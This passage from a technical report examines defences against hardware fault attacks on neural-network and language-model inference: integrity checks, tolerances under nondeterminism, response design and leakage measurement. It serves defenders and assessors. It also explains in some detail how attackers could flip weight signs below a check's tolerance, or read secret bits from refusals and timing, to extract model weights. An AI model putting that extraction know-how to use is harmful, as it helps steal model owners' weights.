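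The test can even miss some faults inside softmax. Hommes and colleagues describe a 2022 attack in which a clock glitch ends the summing loop after the first class. The program then divides the first class's value by itself and leaves the other classes at zero, so the first class gets 100% and the total is still one. The 2022 study proposed counting the loop's iterations, which would catch this fault.

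A second, smaller network can also test whether an output is plausible. Javaheripi and Koushanfar describe an earlier design in which a small checker network classifies the same input. If the two labels differ, the system repeats the inference and accepts the main network's answer. If a weight in memory is damaged, the main network makes the same mistake again, and the system releases the wrong label.

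### Faults in the comparison

Every check ends in a decision to release or withhold the result, and an attacker can target that decision. The original attack requires one fault to corrupt the result and another to skip the comparison. Repeating the comparison at several points forces the attacker to place more faults in the same run. The reference used in the comparison also needs protection. Velčický and colleagues note that one additional fault on RADAR's stored signature can break it, which is why Li and colleagues assume that the signatures are stored in secure on-chip memory.

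On a server, the attacker may also be able to reach the program code. Hommes and colleagues cite work in which flipping a single bit in a machine-learning program's library code reduced a model's accuracy to the level of guessing. A flipped bit in the checking code could disable the check for every later query, and the attacker would not need to time it precisely. The operator can hash the code along with the weights, or run the comparison on a separate machine that releases the result only after its own test.

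Some comparisons fail without an attacker. Under the usual floating-point rules, any comparison with NaN is false, so a program that withholds a result only if the difference is greater than the tolerance will release it when the difference is NaN. Khosla's own analysis contained a mistake of this type, which counted results with non-finite differences as passes and understated detection by up to 14 percentage points. Releasing a result only if the difference is at or below the tolerance fixes the problem.

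An assessor can test the comparison by feeding it NaN, infinity and a grossly wrong result. The assessor can also disable the check and confirm that the service stops answering. If it still answers, an attacker who crashes the check will get unchecked outputs.

### Which check covers which fault

The table assumes one fault at a time, except in the last column. "Output stage" means the steps after the last matrix multiplication, such as softmax.

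| Check | Stored weight | Activation | Output stage | Comparison itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second run from the same memory | misses | catches transient faults | catches transient faults | a second fault can skip it |
| Second machine with its own weights | catches | catches | catches | safer if a third machine compares |
| Majority of three, each with its own weights | catches and corrects | catches and corrects | catches and corrects | a faulty vote releases a wrong answer |
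| Checksum with stored column sums | catches in integer arithmetic, often misses in bfloat16 | misses if the damage precedes the multiplication | misses | a second fault or a NaN can defeat it |
| Hash of all stored weights | catches | misses | misses | a fault on the hash or the code can defeat it |
| Randomised recomputation | misses | catches if the fault hits one calculation | only for operations that have a randomised form | a second fault can skip it |
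| CheckNet | catches large effects only | catches large effects only | catches large effects only | out of the device's reach |
| Probabilities sum to one | misses | misses | catches some | a second fault can skip it |

A model that runs in a private data centre and only answers queries is mainly at risk from accidental errors. Checksums with stored column sums, regular hashing of all the weights, and rerunning a small sample of queries on other machines should detect most of these errors with a few percent more computation.

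On a server that runs other people's programs, the main concern is that Rowhammer will damage the weights. The operator needs to check a hash of every layer as the processor loads the weights, and to keep the reference hashes and the checking code outside the shared memory. Checksums can detect errors in the arithmetic. The operator still needs to separate tenants, because none of these checks can detect an attacker who reads the weights by observing bit flips in their own memory.

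A device that the attacker can open needs more protection against precise transient faults. Its designer could verify each weight as the chip loads it, run the inference twice, use randomised recomputation in the last layer, and repeat the comparison. This at least doubles the running time, and an attacker who can place several faults in one run may still evade these checks. The device also has to keep the result on the chip until the checks finish.

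If inference runs on the attacker's hardware, no check on the returned answer can keep the weights secret. The model's owner can detect wrong answers with CheckNet or by rerunning the inference on trusted machines, but has to protect the weights by other means, such as a secure processor that keeps faulty results from leaving the chip.

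## Setting the tolerance when correct outputs vary

Correct runs of a large language model can differ, so an operator who compares them needs a tolerance, the largest difference the check accepts as normal. If the tolerance is too tight, machines without faults keep failing the check, but if it is too loose, a fault can leak a weight through an answer that passes.

### Why two correct runs differ

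The sum of floating-point numbers depends on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. Adding the first 4 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and the same happens with the second 4. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

A GPU adds thousands of numbers for every activation, and the order depends on how the program divides the work. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself, but if it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the program may split each sum between cores and add the partial totals at the end. How the program divides the work also depends on the GPU model and software version.

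Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that language model outputs vary mainly because the batch size changes from one request to the next. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had blamed parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but repeating a matrix multiplication on the same data gave exactly the same bits 1,000 times in a row.

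The differences are tiny, but a language model can magnify them. If two tokens have almost equal logits, a rounding difference can decide which one the model chooses, and every later token is then based on a different text. The lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the highest-scoring token. The first 102 tokens were the same in every answer. Then 992 answers said he was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". In total there were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. A word-for-word comparison of two of these answers would have reported a mismatch at least 92% of the time on healthy hardware.

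### Making the runs identical

The lab also wrote GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. The lab had put little effort into making either version fast.

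Two popular inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer a deterministic mode. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these modes give identical logits. One test changed the batch. Another had the program generate an answer token by token, then gave a separate copy the prompt plus longer and longer parts of that answer, and compared the two sets of logits at each point. The second test matters for output checks because processing an existing answer takes much less computing time than generating it again. The table gives the share of comparisons in which every bit of the logits matched. FA3 and Triton are two ways of computing attention.

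| Program and mode | Llama 3.1 8B, different batches | Llama 3.1 8B, writing and reading | Gemma 3 4B, different batches | Gemma 3 4B, writing and reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 60% | 14% | 24% | 1% |
| vLLM, deterministic, FA3 | 100% | 100% | 65% | 1% |
| vLLM, deterministic, Triton | 100% | 100% | 82% | 50% |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 100% | 100% | 70% | 1% |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 100% | 1% | 86% | 1% |
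| Vosti | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The prompts were random tokens with lengths chosen to cause mismatches, so ordinary traffic might match more often. Still, an operator can't assume that a deterministic mode works for every model. Outputs from Vosti, the team's own program, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and the team supports this result with a partly machine-checked proof. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode but is slower than the standard modes.

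Other recent work reduces the slowdown differently. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast GPU programs and controls the size of the batches they receive, partly through padding. It reports 15% to 324% more throughput than programs that work the same way for every batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens the fast way, then verifies them and rolls back to the last good token if it finds a mismatch. The method is meant for reproducibility, but the rollback would presumably also correct a token changed by a transient fault.

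If correct runs produce identical scores, the tolerance can be zero, and the check catches any fault that changes even one bit of the compared scores. But both runs must use the same type of GPU and the same software, since Qin and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover different hardware or number formats. The second run still needs its own copy of the weights, because damage to a shared copy could change both runs' scores in the same way and go undetected.

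### Checking answers despite the variation

Many operators use several kinds of GPU, and some outside checkers don't have the provider's exact setup. Researchers have developed statistical checks for these cases, to catch providers who secretly serve a cheaper model or misconfigure the right one.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider stores a fingerprint of the model's activations. Every 32 tokens, it takes the 128 largest activations from the last hidden layer, which rounding affects least, and encodes them in 258 bytes. Storing all the activations for those tokens would take 262 KB for an eight-billion-weight Llama model. The verifier runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the fraction bits differ too much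 on average.

The team chose these limits from measurements. Across two GPU types and three attention programs, the worst honest run had 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt caused at least 67 mismatches, and using a different model caused at least 125. The check therefore made no mistakes in the tests, but the limit of 38 allows almost a third of the exponents to be wrong. The team also found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic.

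Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a check that needs only the text and the random seed. A language model normally picks tokens with some randomness. In the common method they study, the program multiplies a random number for each token by a setting called the temperature, adds the result to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can recreate the random numbers, read the answer in one pass, and calculate for each token

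score = highest total − total of the token the provider returned.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 3.10 for "Queens" and 3.08 for "New". The score is zero if the provider returned "Queens" and 0.02 if it returned "New", a difference that rounding could explain. A token with a total of 0.10 would score 3.00, which is much more suspicious. More than 98% of tokens normally match exactly, so the verifier averages the scores over many tokens.

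The table shows how well this worked for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights when the team accepted several hardware setups as honest. The numbers are AUCs, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Tokens examined | Weights stored in 4 bits | Attention cache stored in 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
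| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Small deviations are hard to detect partly because the check must accept a range of hardware. With the verifier on H200 GPUs, the top 1% of token scores started at 0.61 for an honest A100 setup, but at only 0.52 for an H200 with the wrong cache setting. When the verifier and provider used the same hardware and software, the check reliably detected even the temperature change within a few thousand tokens. An operator can therefore use a tighter tolerance by calibrating each hardware type separately.

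Karvonen and colleagues also propose a fingerprint of the activations, which needs far fewer tokens. Its AUC for detecting 4-bit weights was above 0.999 after two tokens. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a later method, audits randomly chosen requests. Its experiments likewise cover smaller models and reduced precision.

Neither Ong's team nor Karvonen's tested a hardware fault, and *IMMACULATE* reports no such test. A persistent fault that changes many answers would resemble a configuration mistake, so these methods might well detect it. They are less suited to a fault that leaks one weight. The activation fingerprints describe the model's state before its last layer, so they can't show a fault in the last layer's weights, which SNIFF targets. The text-based check includes the last layer, but it gives a score of zero whenever the fault leaves the chosen token unchanged.

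The closest test with injected faults comes from training. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports a detector that raised one false alarm in 1,628 healthy training steps on two small language models. It caught 71% of the injected faults on one model and 63% on the other. It caught 86% and 78% of the faults that corrupted 100,000 values, but only 43% and 41% of those that corrupted ten. Faults designed to reveal a single weight would be even smaller.

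### How many alarms are false

Real corruption is so rare that even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service sends 10 million responses a day, hardware corrupts one response in 10 million, and the check raises a false alarm on one healthy response in 100,000. On an average day, the check raises 100 false alarms and one real alarm. The table repeats this calculation for other false-alarm rates, assuming that the check catches every real error.

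| False-alarm rate per response | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,628 | about 6,100 | about 1 in 6,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | about 1 in 2 |

Karvonen and colleagues focused on a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 batches of tokens, rather than 1 in 100 responses. That rate is reasonable for auditing a provider once a month, but not for deciding whether to release each answer. The second row uses *TrainSDC*'s rate per training step, which may not apply to inference.

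Published tests are also too small to show that a check achieves the lower false-alarm rates. Ong and colleagues saw no false alarms, but they tested about 1,200 responses for each pairing of GPUs, which shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 400. Confirming a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 healthy responses without an alarm. A service that produces 10 million responses a day generates that many in about 43 minutes, so an operator can run this test on its own traffic.

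A hundred false alarms a day are manageable if the operator reruns each flagged response in a slower deterministic mode on a different machine before concluding that there was a fault. This adds only 100 inferences a day. Repeating the same statistical check may not help much, because some prompts are unusually sensitive to rounding and could fail again. Ong and colleagues warn that users might deliberately search for such prompts.

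Counting alarms by machine also helps. If the service has 1,000 machines, 100 false alarms a day average one per machine every ten days. Three on the same machine in one day would happen by chance somewhere in the fleet only about once a week, so a machine that repeatedly has three in a day probably has a defect. Software differences can produce the same pattern, though. When Karvonen and colleagues audited five public providers of a Llama model, two had high scores, probably in large part because they used an older prompt format.

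These odds apply to accidental faults. If an attacker causes 1,000 detectable faults a day, real alarms outnumber false ones by ten to one. An operator who ignores alarms because they are usually false would then miss an attack that the check had detected.

### What passes below the tolerance

Khosla distinguishes two ways to set a tolerance. An engineer can base it on how much outputs vary on healthy hardware, allowing just enough variation to keep false alarms rare. Or they can base it on the harm an error does, as Xie and colleagues did when they set ReaLM's limits to allow perplexity to rise by 0.3 and accuracy to fall by 0.5%. Neither method accounts for what a customer could calculate from an output that passes.

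The SNIFF attack shows why this matters. Reversing the sign of a weight w moves a logit by 2Iw, where I is the activation that the weight multiplies. If I is 0.01 and w is 0.05, the logit moves by

2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.001.

A check with a tolerance of 0.01 accepts a logit change of 0.001 as normal variation. But a customer who sees precise logits and knows that the activation is 0.02 can divide the change by the activation to get the weight, 0.05.

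The attacker can also choose inputs that keep the change below the tolerance. The table shows which weights pass a tolerance of 0.01 at different activations.

| Activation | Weights whose sign flip passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 0.005 |
| 0.1 | up to 0.05 |
| 0.01 | up to 0.5 |

An input with a small activation therefore lets larger weights through too, as long as the scores are precise enough to show the shift. In 32-bit floating point, logits between 1 and 2 come in steps of about one ten-millionth, so a shift of 0.001 is easy to detect. In bfloat16 the steps are about 0.008, so the same shift would usually be rounded away.

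Normal variation makes small shifts harder for both the check and the attacker to detect, but the attacker may be able to measure them by averaging many runs. Suppose honest runs vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.003, for which a tolerance of 0.01 would be roughly suitable. By averaging about 1,800 pairs of normal and faulted runs, the attacker could measure a shift of 0.001 to within about 10%. If the fault persists in memory, the attacker needs only ordinary queries to do this.

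The attacker may not face this variation. An operator might set the tolerance to cover several GPU types and all levels of traffic, while the attacker uses one machine at a quiet hour. If the batch size stays the same, so do the rounding errors, and a single pair of runs may be enough. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that attackers could use the variation to learn about a provider's hardware, batch size or load. This could help them recognise a quiet hour.

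Comparing only the final answers is looser than any numerical tolerance. In *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026), researchers flipped single bits in the running totals of a medical language model while it answered exam questions. Flips in the lower 24 bits had no effect on the output. Flips in the upper eight changed the chosen answer in 5.8% of 86 trials but changed the text in 84.9%, so a check that compared only the answer letters would have missed most of these errors.

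To close the gap, the operator has to make the check at least as precise as the released output. The best option is to run the model deterministically, compare every released score exactly, and use a second copy of the weights. If the hardware makes this impossible, the operator can release only text or round the scores to steps much larger than the tolerance, though rounding only slows the attacker down.

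An assessor can measure the gap by reversing the signs of known weights in a test copy and trying to recover them from the outputs that pass. The inputs should include some that activate each weight only slightly, because an attacker would use those to stay below the tolerance.

### How long corrupted outputs can go unnoticed

Even obvious errors can last for days in a large service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that affected its Claude models in August and September of that year. All three came from software or configuration, not hardware.

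| Cause | Effect | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | weaker answers | 5 August | from 4 September |
| Misconfigured TPU servers | stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | the most probable token sometimes dropped out | 25 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

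The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and the share of affected requests peaked at 16% two days later. Anthropic began to investigate in late August after user complaints increased. The company's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs also had different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

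Rerunning each request on the same type of server might have missed the compiler bug, because both runs could have been wrong. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The faulty operation gave correct results on ordinary processors, so replaying a sample of answers on different hardware could have exposed it.

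A sample like this doesn't need a tight tolerance to catch large errors. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' simulations, a bug made the Qwen model choose randomly between its two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Averaging the scores didn't reveal the bug on mixed hardware, but counting only the largest deviations perfectly separated buggy runs from honest ones using 10,000 tokens, or about 20 long answers.

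After the incident, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Both measures could shorten a similar incident. Neither would detect a fault that moves one logit by 0.001, because the answer would read the same, and users would have no reason to complain.

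## Responding to a failed check and measuring what still leaks

An attacker who causes a fault can watch how the service responds when a check fails. Even if the service withholds the wrong answer, its refusal can reveal a secret bit, so the response should be designed as carefully as the check.

| Response to a failed check | What an attacker can still see | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
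| Visible refusal | the refusal | an answer, whenever hardware errs or the check raises a false alarm |
| Silent recomputation | a longer delay, extra power use | a little time |
| Majority of three runs | usually nothing, or a refusal if no two runs agree | three times the computing for every answer |
| Random substitute answer | a changed answer when the input is repeated | the correct answer, without any warning |
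| Reloading the weights | a pause or restart | the service while the weights load |
| Lockout after repeated failures | every failure up to the limit | the whole service, if false alarms or a vandal reach the limit |

### Hiding a failure

Suppose a device needs 20 milliseconds for an inference and checks each weight as it loads it. An attacker forces the top bit of a weight to 1. If the bit was already 1, the answer arrives after 20 milliseconds. If it was 0, the check fails, and the device runs the inference again and returns the right answer after 40 milliseconds. The attacker sees no refusal or wrong answer, but can still learn the bit's original value from the response time.

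The device can hide the delay from a second run by releasing every answer after 40 milliseconds, which doubles the usual wait. This may be enough to stop a remote attacker. An attacker holding the device can measure its power consumption and see whether it spent the second 20 milliseconds computing or waiting. To hide a failed check from this attacker, the device would have to run every inference twice, even when the first run passes.

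Majority voting avoids this problem because all three runs happen every time. An outvoted run must not trigger anything an outsider can notice, such as an error message or the removal of a server from the pool.

Returning a random label after a failed check is a poor response. An attacker who has already seen the correct label for an input will notice when it changes, just as attackers noticed the scrambled outputs of infective countermeasures in cryptography. With ten classes, a random label differs from the correct one 90% of the time. Honest users get wrong answers that look normal, which could be dangerous in a medical or industrial device.

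If a persistent fault has damaged the stored weights, recomputation and voting don't help. The operator has to reload the weights from a clean copy and verify them. Seven billion 16-bit weights take up 14 GB, so loading them from a drive that reads 7 GB a second causes a two-second pause, which users will notice. Keeping a verified spare copy in memory removes most of the pause but doubles the memory needed for the weights.

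Reloading also stops the attacker from sending more queries to the damaged model. On a shared machine, though, reloading the weights to a new place in memory after every failure would help a DeepSteal attacker, who needs to move them next to vulnerable cells.

A sensor can trigger a refusal that doesn't depend on the secret. Breier and Hou describe detectors that raise an alert at a sudden change in the electromagnetic field, and light sensors or wire meshes that detect when someone opens the chip's package. Such a sensor reacts to the disturbance itself, so if it catches every shot, the device refuses whether the targeted bit was 0 or 1, and the refusal reveals nothing about the bit. But an attacker with more precise equipment may stay below the sensor's threshold, so the device still needs to check the result.

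### Streamed answers

Chatbots usually show each token as soon as the model generates it. If a check runs only at the end, the user has already received the corrupted tokens. Deleting them from the screen doesn't help, because the attacker's program can save everything that arrives.

Holding back the whole answer solves this, but the user sees nothing until the answer is finished. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds. Checking and releasing the answer in blocks of 32 tokens cuts the initial wait to about 0.64 seconds, plus the time for the check. Checks on each matrix multiplication can finish before each token is released, so they add less delay, but they cover fewer kinds of fault.

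Releasing text in blocks also creates a timing signal. If a block fails its check and the server generates it again, the text pauses for another 0.64 seconds. The server can hide one such pause by waiting an extra 0.64 seconds at the start to build a reserve of text, then releasing it at a steady pace. A second failure in the same answer would still cause a visible pause, unless the server generates text faster than it releases it and can rebuild the reserve.

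A service that also returns token scores could stream the text immediately and hold back the scores, which reveal more, until the checks finish. Few people reading a chatbot's answer need the scores right away. Delaying them reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it, because a fault can still change the text.

### How much a lockout gives away

With a lockout, each failure may still reveal something, but the number of failures is limited. The convolutional network that Hector and colleagues attacked has 89,440 weights, each with one most significant bit. Suppose half of these bits are 0, every fault on a 0 causes a refusal, and the device locks permanently after 100 refusals.

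The attacker tests each bit once. On average, it takes 200 faults to reach 100 refusals, and every fault reveals a bit, because a normal answer means the bit was 1. The attacker therefore learns

200 / 89,440 = 0.22%

of the most significant bits. Chance makes the number vary, but it will usually be between about 170 and 230. That is far too little to train a good copy. With 60% of these bits, Hector's team still got a copy that was only about 41% accurate.

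If other devices hold the same model, the attacker can test a different part of it on each one. Learning 90% of the bits would take about 400 devices, which would cost around $8,000 at $20 apiece. That might be worth paying for a valuable model. A manufacturer could make the results from different devices harder to combine by storing the neurons in a different secret order on each device. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, together with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. This defense would need testing against attackers who try to match neurons between devices.

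The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **Half the bits are 0.** If 90% of a group of bits are 1, an attacker can test about 1,000 of them before the 100th refusal, although many would have been easy to guess. If most are 0, the attacker can get the same advantage with a fault that forces bits to 0.
- **Every fault on a 0 causes a refusal.** This fits a check on each weight as it loads. A check on the final scores misses some changes, so the attacker has to retest some bits with other inputs, but normal answers don't count towards the limit.
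- **Every fault hits its target.** A shot that misses looks like a 1.
- **The attacker can't interfere with the counter.** Cutting the power before the device saves a refusal would defeat the limit. The device can prevent this by raising the count before each inference and lowering it only after the check passes, but this takes two memory writes per inference, and some kinds of memory wear out.
- **The count never resets.** A limit of 100 refusals a day would let the attacker read all 89,440 bits from one device in about 15 months.

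A permanent count of failed checks can also lock out honest owners. A device that runs one inference a second, with one false alarm per 100,000 inferences, would reach a limit of 100 failed checks after about 116 days. Resetting the count daily avoids this but helps an attacker who can spread faults over many days. On a shared server, locking the whole service would let anyone who can cause 100 faults shut it down for everyone.

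### Bits per fault

Responses are easier to compare with a measure of how much each fault reveals. Let B be the secret bit and O everything the observer records after one fault. The leakage is the mutual information between them,

I(B; O) = H(B) − H(B | O),

where H(B) is the observer's uncertainty about the bit before the fault and H(B | O) is the average uncertainty afterwards. If the observer thinks the bit is 0 with probability p, the uncertainty is

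h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This is 1 when both values are equally likely and 0 when the observer is certain.

Suppose a check on the final scores catches 40% of the faults that change a weight. Out of 1,000 faults, 500 hit a 0 and cause 200 refusals. A refusal means the bit was 0. The other 800 faults lead to normal answers, and in 300 of these cases (37.5%) the bit was 0. The uncertainty after a normal answer is h(0.375) = 0.954 bits, so the average uncertainty over all 1,000 faults is 0.8 × 0.954 = 0.763 bits. The leakage is therefore 1 − 0.763, or about 0.24 bits per fault.

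The next table does the same for other responses, again with both values equally likely. In the third-to-last row, the network adds a delay with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, and the observer notes only whether the answer came later than the midpoint between the two average times.

| Response | Signal seen if the bit is 0 | Signal seen if the bit is 1 | Leakage, bits per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
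| Refusal, every changed weight caught | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Refusal, 40% of changes caught | 40% | 0% | 0.24 |
| Random label out of ten | 90% | 0% | 0.76 |
| Recomputation, delay measured exactly | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Recomputation, delay seen through the network | 58% | 42% | 0.02 |
| Recomputation, no visible difference | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Sensor that stops every faulted run | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Network delay makes a single fault nearly useless to the attacker, but the attacker can repeat the fault. Averaging the timings from 100 faults on the same bit would reduce the chance of a wrong guess from 42% to about 2%.

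A persistent fault makes it much easier for an attacker to repeat a query, so anyone measuring leakage has to state how many queries follow each fault. *A Fault Analytic Method against HB+* (2010) gives an example from an authentication protocol for very simple devices. For each secret bit, the attacker injects one fault, runs the authentication several times and takes the majority result.

| Runs after one fault | Chance of guessing the bit wrongly | Information gained, in bits |
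|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0.29 |
| 7 | 2.9% | 0.81 |
| 11 | 0.9% | 0.92 |
| 17 | 0.2% | 0.98 |

### A test with one secret bit

An assessor can measure this leakage by building two versions of the model that differ in one known bit, applying the same fault to both, and trying to tell them apart from outside. In the toy classifier, one version could have a weight of 50 (00110010) and the other −78 (10110010). A fault that forces the top bit to 1 changes only the first version.

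These versions already give different correct answers, since the probability of "cat" is 82% in one and 26% in the other. Comparing their faulted outputs directly would mix up this ordinary difference with the effect of the fault. The assessor should run each input with and without the fault and record how the response changes. The record should cover everything the assumed attacker can observe:

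- the label, scores or text
- refusals, restarts and error counters
- the time to the first token and to the end of the answer
- power consumption, if the attacker can hold the device

The test program should pick the version at random for each run. Otherwise, a machine that slowly warms up could make whichever version ran second look slower. It also helps to hide from the measuring software which version is running.

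Two control experiments show whether the test works. The observer should identify the bit easily when the check is set to refuse visibly, and should do no better than guessing when given two identical copies under different names. The assessor then repeats the test for large and small weights in several layers, because the response may hide some faults but not others.

Mutual information is easy to estimate when the observer records one of a few outcomes, such as "refused" or "answered". With detailed timings or power measurements, a small sample can seem to contain information by chance. The assessor can reduce this error by developing a guessing rule on one set of runs and testing it on another.

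### Statistical tests from cryptography

Evaluators of cryptographic devices usually begin with a method called test vector leakage assessment (TVLA). It divides measurements into two groups and asks whether their averages differ by more than chance would explain. *SPARC* (2026) uses it on simulated processors, with matched runs that differ only in the secret key. Welch's t-test then gives

t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A / number in A + variance of B / number in B).

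Evaluators normally report leakage if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5. Suppose recomputation adds 20 milliseconds in one version, and network delays have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. The device will usually pass with 50 runs per version, where t will be about 2, but the same leak will usually make it fail with 500, where t will be about 6.3.

A pass means only that the test found no leak with the number of measurements taken, as *Mitigating Power Attacks through Fine-Grained Instruction Reordering* (2021) points out. *Rosita* (2019) gives 10,000 measurements for security level 3 and 100,000 for level 4. An inference took 0.15 seconds on the microcontroller in the safe-error trial, so 100,000 faulted runs would take about four hours for each bit tested.

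A failed test doesn't show how serious the leak is. *The uncertainty of Side-Channel Analysis* (2020) notes that these tests neither quantify leakage nor indicate whether an attacker could exploit it. Even a tiny difference produces a large t-statistic with enough measurements, so the assessor should also report the bits leaked per fault.

The standard t-test can also miss leaks because it compares averages at one point in time. Suppose a device randomly answers early or late, but its delays in two successive runs always match if a secret bit is 0 and always differ if it is 1. Each delay has the same average whether the bit is 0 or 1, so the device passes the test, but anyone who compares the two delays learns the bit. Extensions of the test examine several points together. For refusals and other counted outcomes, evaluators can use Pearson's chi-squared test, which *Application-Specific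 Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) lists among the common methods.

Checking the result repeatedly while the test is still running makes false alarms more likely. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *The Price of Peeking*, measured this on electromagnetic recordings from a chip running the encryption standard ML-KEM. They labelled the recordings at random, so any leak the test detected was a false alarm. Applying the 4.5 threshold repeatedly raised a false alarm in 2.7% to 12.9% of trials, depending on the recording, compared with 0% to 4.7% when they applied it only at the end.

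Their alternative treats the test as a series of bets on which label belongs to which measurement. If the measurements contain no information about the labels, the bets are fair, and the chance of the starting money ever growing 20-fold is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check the result after every pair of measurements and stop as soon as the money has grown that much. For weak leaks, this took 1.68 to 2.38 times as many measurements as a fixed-size test. On clear recordings, it typically stopped after 2% to 8% of the 4,096 measurements allowed. All the recordings came from one device and none involved faults, but stopping early would be useful when every measurement requires a laser shot.

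### Certification in 2026

The closest established certification is for security chips, such as those in smart cards. Eurosmart's *Security IC Platform Protection Profile*, version 2.0, which updates a 2014 version, sets out what such a chip must withstand. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, BSI (2026), certified the profile on 25 February 2026, and the certification is valid until February 2036.

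The profile lists the threat "Forced Information Leakage", in which an attacker causes a malfunction to make the chip reveal confidential data. It also lists processing time and power consumption among the ways information can leak. If the chip can't operate safely, it must enter a secure state, for example through a reset, and it may stop operating. For a neural network, a reset that happens only when a secret bit is 0 would still leak that bit, so an evaluator needs to check whether the response leaks information as well as whether it occurs.

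A chip certified under this profile could run a small neural network, but the certificate wouldn't automatically cover the network's software. The profile treats that software as something the chip protects, and leaves the security of the software itself to a separate evaluation. A certificate for a security chip also doesn't cover an AI accelerator elsewhere in the same product.

ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* describes a voluntary EU scheme under which manufacturers can have chips, other hardware and software certified. An Infineon security chip received a certificate at the scheme's "High" level in 2026, according to BSI's *Cybersecurity Certification EUCC-3087-2026-02-0001* (2026). GlobalPlatform (2025) publishes a PSA Certified profile for chips in connected devices, with a requirement called "Limited Physical Attacker Resistance". A buyer should check whether a chip's certificate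 includes this requirement.

ICMC's *From Glitches to Leaks* (2026), an abstract from a conference on cryptographic modules, calls attacks on AI inference a blind spot in current evaluation frameworks. The researchers used a commercial neural processor's electromagnetic emissions to time faults that made it miss objects and report ones that weren't there. They propose a structured test framework for AI hardware. Hettinga's *Laying the groundwork for robust AI certifications* reports that CEA-Leti, the French institute behind much of the safe-error research, presents its laser tests as preparation for future AI certification.

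Until a certificate covers the whole inference system, a buyer should ask the supplier for the results of the two-version test, including the faults used, the number of runs, the signals recorded and the estimated leakage in bits per fault.
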